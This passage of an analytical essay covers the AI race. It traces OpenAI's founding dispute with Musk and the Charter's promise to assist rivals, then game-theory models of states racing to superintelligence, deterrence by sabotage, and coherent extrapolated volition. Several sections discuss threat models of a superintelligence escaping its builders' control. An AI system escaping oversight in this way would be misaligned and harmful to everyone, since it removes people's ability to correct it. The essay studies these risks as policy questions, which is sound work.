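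Sutskever and Brockman didn't believe that he would. On 20 September they sent an email headed "Honest Thoughts", warning Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job. They feared that, whatever he intended now, he would keep control once the company made real progress. Musk had argued that they had power over him because they could leave. They answered that a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any person who might leave.

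Their objection resembles the problem with team A's promise of total safety in the 2013 model. In 2017, Musk might have meant to give up control later, but control would be worth more to him as AGI came closer, giving him more reason to break his promise. The founders needed a structure that prevented him from breaking it.

They also reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared this fear, and that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

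In January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He endorsed a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla to fund its work. Even with Tesla's support, Musk thought the chance of matching Google was only slightly above zero. OpenAI's leaders refused, and he left the board in February. The group had formed to stop one company from controlling AI, but it split over who would control OpenAI, and in 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI.

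### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in early 2024, accusing them of stealing a charity by adding a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the company's restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. They also said that he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control and that he sued only after founding a competitor.

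On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis in Chinese, explains that under the verdict form, jurors were not to consider whether OpenAI had breached its charitable duties if they found that the deadline had passed. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose, or what Musk and the others had really wanted. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt nevertheless told reporters that the finding confirmed "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

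According to Gold and Delouya, the trial showed how far the wish to overtake Google had shaped OpenAI's founding. It also revealed text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed possibly buying OpenAI together. In 2016 Musk had written that no one company or person should control AI, which is hard to reconcile with a purchase by two men who each ran an AI developer. But his complaint in court that he had given the founders "free funding to create a startup" closely matches his reply to "Honest Thoughts" in 2017, so he had held that grievance for years before he had a rival company to promote.

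Musk vowed to appeal, and the day after the verdict he asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately. Mondaq's account, which runs to August, records neither a ruling on that request nor an appeal. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending when the judge appointed a mediator in July. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a second antitrust case, brought by Musk's companies in Texas, will go to trial on 15 March 2027. The parties in these cases are arguing about exclusive contracts and access to the iPhone, not about who should control AGI.

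### Fear, money or both

Fear of Google seems to have influenced the founders' decisions. Altman and Musk wrote about it before OpenAI had anything to sell, and Musk then gave tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit in which he owned no shares. But Altman hoped to recruit Musk and may have mentioned Google because he knew it would persuade him. OpenAI's moral purpose also helped with hiring. As DeepMind prepared its counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the recruits were in high spirits and saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

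"Honest Thoughts" is stronger evidence, because Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their main donor by sending it. They also told Musk they would give up their shares and personal control if that was what it took to work with him. But they admitted in the same email that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had stopped them from raising their concerns about control earlier. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive. The founders evidently thought that even a cofounder who feared a dictatorship could have other motives too.

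In a January 2018 email, Brockman made a moral argument that he also thought would help OpenAI. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and refuse to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the 2013 model, this would put OpenAI's enmity below 1, because even a disliked rival's safe victory would be better than a catastrophe. But he put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. He may have been sincere and still expected the position to attract staff and donors.

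Nearly all the founders wanted things that also served their own interests. Musk feared concentrated power and asked for control of the company. Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk's control, and by resisting it they kept a say in the company. Fear of a rival can explain why OpenAI exists, but it is hard to distinguish from ambition unless it leads someone to give up something valuable.

Anthropic provides weaker evidence of a similar pattern. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021, so a disagreement among people worried about AI again led to a new competitor. In his 2026 essays, Amodei argues for staying in the race because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because a responsible company can push its competitors to behave better. The first reason is a fear about who will control AI, like Altman's in 2015. The second would apply even if Anthropic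 had no objection to its rivals' goals. But Amodei wrote five years after the founding, as head of a company that benefits from both arguments, so the essays are weak evidence of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

### The promise in the Charter

In April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles OpenAI meant to follow. Musk, by then off the board, replied that it sounded fine. In the published version, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to act a certain way only if the other party does something specified.

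In the 2013 model, even developers with similar goals may cut precautions when each knows only its own capability. The promise could make such a race safer, because if the weaker team joins the stronger one, the combined team has no rival and can take every precaution. But the promise doesn't cover a rival whose values OpenAI rejects. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman thought Hassabis might create a dictatorship, so they would have had good reason to exclude DeepMind, which OpenAI had been founded to beat.

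OpenAI left most of the conditions undefined. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but didn't explain what would make a project value-aligned or safety-conscious. It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a rival put its own chance at 60 per cent and OpenAI's staff put it at 40, the Charter would provide no way to settle the disagreement. If OpenAI thought both companies had a 60 per cent chance, it could claim that the rival wasn't ahead. Yet the 2013 model predicts that teams will take the most risks when they know they are evenly matched.

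The Charter appoints no outside judge, so OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether to stop competing. They would have to concede that a competitor was both trustworthy and ahead just when they had the most to lose by doing so. They might also lack the facts, since the competitor could keep its best results secret. Even people who had once agreed on a mission might not recognise each other as value-aligned. According to The Verge, Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission, yet in 2024 the company told him to compete "in the marketplace rather than the courtroom".

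If OpenAI decided that a project qualified, its promise would require it to stop competing, but the two would still have to agree on how OpenAI would help. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and doesn't specify whether assistance means lending staff, handing over computing power or sharing research.

### Whether OpenAI could be held to it

OpenAI initially gave the promise some legal support. In March 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money, it drafted a post explaining that the company's main duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Investors and employees signed agreements that this duty came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. In the draft, OpenAI also restated its promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned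 organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing.

These terms would have made it harder for investors to object if OpenAI kept its promise, but they gave competitors and the public no obvious way to enforce it. The nonprofit's board could have ordered the company to step aside. But when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days and the board was replaced, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. That dispute wasn't about the promise, but it shows how hard it can be for a board to overrule a chief executive. Musk's case shows how little a donor may be able to do. He spent two years in court over OpenAI's founding purpose and never obtained a ruling on whether the company had betrayed it.

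OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise, along with a cap on investors' profits, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But a promise with no penalty changes a company's incentives only if breaking it would damage something the company values, such as its reputation or the loyalty of its staff. Brockman's remarks about the moral high ground suggest that OpenAI's leaders once cared about both. Musk and xAI now accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. Such a restriction, if proven, would be hard to reconcile with a readiness to help a competitor win.

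In 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) quotes the aim as ensuring that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". But to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing, OpenAI would have to give up commercial success for the sake of its mission. The Foundation could presumably still order the company to step aside, but this stated aim does not require it to.

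In late April 2026, Altman published five new principles for OpenAI. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they put more weight on staying competitive and contain no promise to step aside. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the mission statement for 2024 no longer mentioned safety. Yet in June 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact. The pauses OpenAI announced later that year applied to its own work and didn't oblige it to help anyone else.

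OpenAI would also give up far more by keeping the promise now than it would have in 2018. It was then a nonprofit that was short of money and, in Musk's view, certain to lose to Google, so it would have given up little by joining a stronger project. By May 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

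## The race between states and whether fear of catastrophe can stop it

OpenAI's founders argued that somebody other than Google should build AI first. American officials and executives now make much the same argument about China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called winning the race "imperative", and Rendall and colleagues quote the president's summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

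States have less reason than companies to trust a rival's promise, because no court or government can enforce promises between states. A state can also attack a rival's project. But a catastrophe would ruin the winning state along with everyone else, so fear of catastrophe might hold both sides back.

### The case for getting there before China

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a country that controls it while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage; each nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing for it or soon will be. People who accept these assumptions tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever its rival does.

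Supporters of racing also answer the objection that haste is dangerous. Alignment researchers may need advanced systems to study, and such systems may eventually do some of the research, so a slowdown could delay safety work too. Aschenbrenner added that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to work on alignment. The 2013 model partly supports him, since a leader with a wide and publicly known lead can take more precautions.

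### Why racing could be self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar assumptions but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that a country would need to race only if these assumptions held, but that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

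If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. Either might attack American data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, betting that the United States wouldn't respond with an all-out nuclear war. The attack would have to come before the project succeeded, because afterwards the attacker could no longer defend itself.

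The United States would avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing it. It could try to keep the project secret, but the construction, energy use and staff would be hard to hide, and the Soviet Union obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a lead big enough to allow extra alignment work but not big enough to provoke an attack.

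Better security wouldn't solve the problem. Rivals can keep up with the project if their spies can steal the research, but they have more reason to attack it if the spies can't. Strict secrecy would also concentrate the work in fewer places, which a single strike could destroy.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. To provide a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve so quickly that no other country could catch up, leaving little time to check whether control methods designed for weaker systems still worked.

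Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy. A company, project leader or part of the security services that controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, and could use that advantage to stage a coup. Sutskever and Brockman raised a similar worry about Musk in 2017. If the United States won the race, most Americans' values might still not prevail, especially if the winners had worked quickly and in secret.

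Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add slower dangers. Repeated disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse, or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI, even AI that does what its users want, until nobody can take control back. They stress that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If a race carried five independent risks of 3 per cent each, the chance of at least one disaster would be 14 per cent.

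### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust game. If their payoff table is read as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will do the same.

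The result depends heavily on the claim that racing while the rival holds back is worth much less than mutual restraint. This is plausible for a state that cares only about its survival, because such a state gains little by defeating a rival that isn't building anything. But a state that wants to impose its values on the world would gain much more. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei wrote in 2024 about using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read this might doubt that Americans wanted only to survive.

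In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds. If it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, it would do better to wait.

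Katzke and Futerman rely on verification rather than promises because they think no realistic commitment is strong enough when a state's survival is at stake. Inspections can show a state that its rival isn't racing, though the state would still want to race if its rival did. But inspections also tend to expose military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare.

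Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to monitor than AI in general. Building it with current methods would require enormous data centres, which other countries could see, and the civilian economy wouldn't yet depend on it. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make monitoring harder. Rendall and colleagues think algorithms will probably improve enough in the long run for developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification might therefore work for some years and then fail.

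### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint from May 2026, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before two self-interested states will stop racing. The model has four variables:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.
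- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty, determines how often the weaker state wins.

The researchers describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always does. In practice σ measures luck and equals 1 divided by what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

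Each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which gives its system a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Racing also adds 0.15 to the state's effective capability. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. Both are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

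The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI experts. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. These surveys estimated the overall risk, but the model depends on how much racing adds to that risk compared with pausing, which they did not measure.

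The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they may both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table uses the model's formulas to show the range of C for each world when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | Equal states | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
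| Preemption | below 1.59 | below 2.79 | below 1.35 |
| Trust | 1.59 to 8.86 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never |
| Subversion | never | never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.86 | above 4.31 | above 3.56 |

Mutual pausing is harder when one state has a small lead than when the two are exactly equal. A state that is 0.1 behind can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If it is 0.2 behind, racing raises its chance only from 12 to 38 per cent, and the leader can then reasonably pause even though the laggard races.

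C can also be converted into enmity, which equals 1/(1 + C) when W is 1. For two equal states with σ = 0.1, mutual pausing is stable if enmity is below about 0.39, but a state will pause while its rival races only if its own enmity is below about 0.10. A government that believes "Better dead than Red" has a C of 0 or less and always races.

A smaller prize and more luck both make restraint easier. If the prize W falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.81. If the luck parameter σ rises to 0.2 instead, the threshold for C is 0.76.

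In this model, a "pause" means slow, perfectly safe development. When both states pause, one of them still wins, so if the states are equal and W is 1, each expects a payoff of 0.5. Under a real moratorium, neither would win, and each state would compare racing with the status quo. A state that prefers its present position to an even chance of supremacy would find a moratorium more attractive than the model's pause, provided it could trust its rival to comply.

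*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains why C could be so large. An uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its builder directly, even if it is as intelligent as its designers hoped. The essay compares racing towards it to deploying a device of unknown power "in a laboratory you cannot evacuate". A nuclear weapon, by contrast, mainly threatens the enemy, and its builder has to fear only retaliation.

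Rendall and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the potential harm as great. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since then. But people can worry about AI without believing that a catastrophe would be several times worse than losing to China. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration still cites the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI. They concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

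### How a shared catastrophe can drop out of the decision

A worse catastrophe makes a moratorium more attractive in this model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the seemingly opposite result that the severity of a failure has no effect on when players deploy AGI. In Tan's model, two equal players are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy before the other does.

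Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of catastrophe to each player. The AGI works safely with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D.

A player prefers to go first if the first amount is larger. Both amounts include (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and the player deploys as soon as πV is greater than I.

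Suppose π is 0.8, V is 2, I is 1 and D is 10. The expected value is −1.4 for deploying first and −2 for letting the rival deploy, so the player deploys despite expecting a loss. If D rises to 100, the two values become −19.4 and −20, and the player still deploys.

Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, players are willing to deploy once V passes 1.25, but deploying isn't worth the risk to the deploying player until V reaches 3.75. If D is 100, that second threshold rises to 26.25. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which deployment harms the players without making them less willing to deploy.

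He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. As long as deterrence holds, a country that doesn't strike first survives, and more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because the rival's system could kill everyone just as easily.

The danger can even encourage a player to deploy if it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6. Going first then reduces the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and it is worth 2 if D is 10 and 20 if D is 100. If each player believes it is the more careful one, both will hurry, and a greater fear of catastrophe will make them hurry more.

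For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race by frightening people. The disaster would raise their estimate of D without making second place better, and it could increase the saviour premium. He proposes changing the payoffs instead. A developer could post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the distortion completely, and Tan admits nobody could afford that. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example with D at 10, giving the loser a 40 per cent share would delay deployment until the two players together could expect to benefit.

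### Fitting the two results together

A simplified example, which neither paper contains, shows how both results can be true. Two equal states, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and if they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. In each cell, A's expected payoff comes first.

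| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C, 0.425 − 0.15C |

The moratorium result comes from the column where B pauses. A can then avoid all risk of catastrophe by pausing too, and does so if 0.5 is at least 0.85 − 0.15C, which requires C to be at least 2.33. If B races, which is the column behind Tan's result, the risk is 15 per cent whatever A does. Both of A's payoffs then include the same loss of 0.15C, so A compares 0.425 with 0 and races, however large C is.

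Tan draws a similar distinction between his own model, which he thinks describes players already racing, and a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which he thinks describes players before a race starts. In the RAND model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

But the size of the catastrophe matters when A is unsure what B will do. If C is 4, A should pause if it is more than 63 per cent confident that B will pause. If C is 10, it needs to be only 27 per cent confident. Fear of catastrophe can't restrain a state that is certain its rival is racing, but it can reduce how much an uncertain state must trust its rival before pausing.

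The cancellation also depends on A's choice having no effect on the risk once B is racing. But if luck plays some part in the race, a pausing state can still win. In the moratorium model with σ = 0.1, a state that pauses while an equal rival races wins 18 per cent of the time, and its victory is always safe. This lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 per cent, so a large enough C, 8.86 in this case, can make pausing worthwhile even against a racing rival.

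A second racer could also make the first more reckless. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent if one state races and 30 per cent if both do. Against a racing rival, A now gets 0.35 − 0.30C by racing and −0.15C by pausing, so it should pause whenever C is above 2.33. The 2013 model supports this assumption, because in it a competitor's presence leads each team to take fewer precautions. Tan's result holds exactly only if A's entry leaves B's behaviour unchanged.

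The cancellation can also fail because of timing. If the rival needs another year before it can deploy, a state can use that year for safety research without losing the race. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring could reduce the pressure to race while both sides are far from finishing. But monitoring would also reveal when one side was close, and the other might then deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

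### Whether China is racing

Much therefore depends on what each state believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation would help China.

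The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and at one point allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected Chinese superintelligence to threaten its survival would be unlikely to allow such sales.

There is some evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced that it planned to build superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. After prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence the following month, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited Wu's plan as proof that an American moratorium would only help China. But the plan is Alibaba's, not the Chinese government's, and several American companies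 have similar ambitions. A Chinese government project might also remain secret in its early stages, so the apparent absence of one offers only limited reassurance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible. A country's choice also affects its opponent's. If the United States announces a race, Chinese officials who doubted there was a race will have a reason to join it. In the simplified example, both states would then move from the column where they can avoid a catastrophe to the one where each thinks it has nothing to gain by stopping.

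Domestic politics could make restraint harder than these models suggest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats each state as a single player but acknowledges that an American president faces an election every four years. A government might accept a policy that harms the country in the long run if it helps win the next election.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain a state that fears neither a catastrophe nor its rival. A state that comes close to superintelligence endangers the others whether it keeps or loses control of the system. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage its project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter it from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

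Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another, because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. To keep the relationship stable, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

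Sabotage changes the payoffs without requiring anyone to keep a promise. In the simplified example with C = 1, mutual pausing is worth 0.50 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.70. If the rival can destroy the racing state's project and then win safely, racing is worse than pausing once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 29 per cent. Even a state that thought a catastrophe no worse than losing would be better off pausing once that chance exceeded 41 per cent.

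*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. These show that states do attack dangerous projects, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

Seeing a rival's progress may be the harder condition to meet. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state can see a rival's large data centre but not its better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that defining thresholds for escalation and monitoring rival projects have no tidy technical solution. If states disagree about which projects are dangerous, one may attack work that the other considers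 ordinary.

A state may also doubt that its rival would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that cyberattacks could stop a project, and a missile strike would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless, especially if its officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. A state could exploit this reluctance by protecting its computers against cyberattack, leaving its rival to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

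On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think that a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In the simplified example with C = 1, a state that lets a racing rival finish has an expected payoff of −0.15. If it were certain to stop the project and then win, and a war would be as bad as a catastrophe, it should accept a risk of war of more than 50 per cent, so its threat to stop the project would be both credible and dangerous.

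Nuclear deterrence avoids part of this problem because a state that already has the weapons only has to refrain from using them, and a threat to retaliate can remain unused for decades. Under MAIM, a state must stop its rival before the rival finishes, and must do so again whenever another project comes close. It may start a war over a project that would have failed if it acts too early, or lose the ability to act if it waits too long.

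Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence, but they prefer cooperation and list preventive war among the dangers of a race. A state would also be more likely to attack a rival that couldn't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate it. Sabotage might therefore help enforce an agreement by punishing states that break it, but relying on sabotage instead of an agreement would be risky.

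### Whether a lead would be decisive

Both the case for racing and the case for sabotage depend on the premise that a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to destroy a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon or defeat its army with advanced drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also be able to prevent nuclear retaliation.

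Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence could produce such a monopoly because it would speed up all military research at once. It might locate every mobile missile launcher, or confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. They compare the possible gap between a state with superintelligence and its rivals to the gap between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. They also quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could plausibly compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead could be worth ten years of ordinary research.

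The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics point out that an invention cannot change a war until it has been procured and produced. Espionage could also shorten any lead. A design for a perfect missile defence would not protect a country until it had built the interceptors, and its rivals could use some of that time to steal the design or find a way around it.

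Katzke and Futerman think that whether a lead becomes decisive would depend on how fast AI improves. If it improved gradually, countries falling behind would notice and could intervene or steal the technology. Knowledge would also spread across borders, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies, so a country could remain competitive without being at the frontier. They conclude that a lead is likely to become decisive only after a sudden leap, which is also when a loss of control is most likely.

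This strengthens their claim that racing is self-defeating, but it leaves out an intermediate case. A country might gain subnuclear dominance from specialised cyberweapons and drones without building anything that could escape its control. The prize would be smaller than control of the world's future, but a government might still race for it, and fear of a runaway superintelligence would give it little reason to stop.

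A less decisive lead would make restraint easier. In the simplified example, losing safely is worth nothing, and mutual pausing requires a C of at least 2.33. If the loser remained secure enough to value its position at 0.5, a C of 0.67 would be enough. At 0.7, mutual pausing would hold even if C were zero. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate other nations and they have time to catch up.

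Governments will have to act on their beliefs about whether superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage long before anyone can test those beliefs. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Two countries could therefore go to war over an advantage that neither would have gained.

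## Coherent extrapolated volition as a goal that rivals could accept

A developer that fears a rival's victory may mainly fear the goals the rival would give its AI. If all developers intended to give a superintelligence the same goal, and each could accept that goal, it would matter much less who finished first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, wherever their wishes agreed. He intended the proposal, usually called CEV, partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design.

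### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so his volition is box B, the box he would ask for if he knew the facts.

The AI would extrapolate a person's volition by working out what they would want if they had more knowledge, more time to think and the character they wish they had. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The AI would also try to predict how people would change one another's minds.

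It would do this for everyone alive and act where the results agreed. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article that Yudkowsky helped to write, gives an example in which nearly everyone wants the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

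Yudkowsky intended the procedure only as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. Rivals could therefore agree to start with CEV while still disagreeing about what the future should look like. If people's extrapolated wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

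People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI. He replied that terrorists who hadn't solved alignment would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as careless academics might fill it with tiny smiley faces. He thought everyone would die in either case, and that the academics were far more likely to build such an AI first.

He then imagined terrorists who are skilled enough to solve alignment and still hold al-Qaeda's moral views, but who fear that their own errors could ruin the future of Islam. As a thought experiment, one of them asks what they could tell an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even his errors would not ruin that future.

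The terrorists could tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would ignore them. He would have a reason to listen only if they gave him advice he would also want them to follow. So they would tell him to distrust his present beliefs and extrapolate what he would want if he knew more. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims. The terrorists expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam and he doesn't, but both sides can follow this advice.

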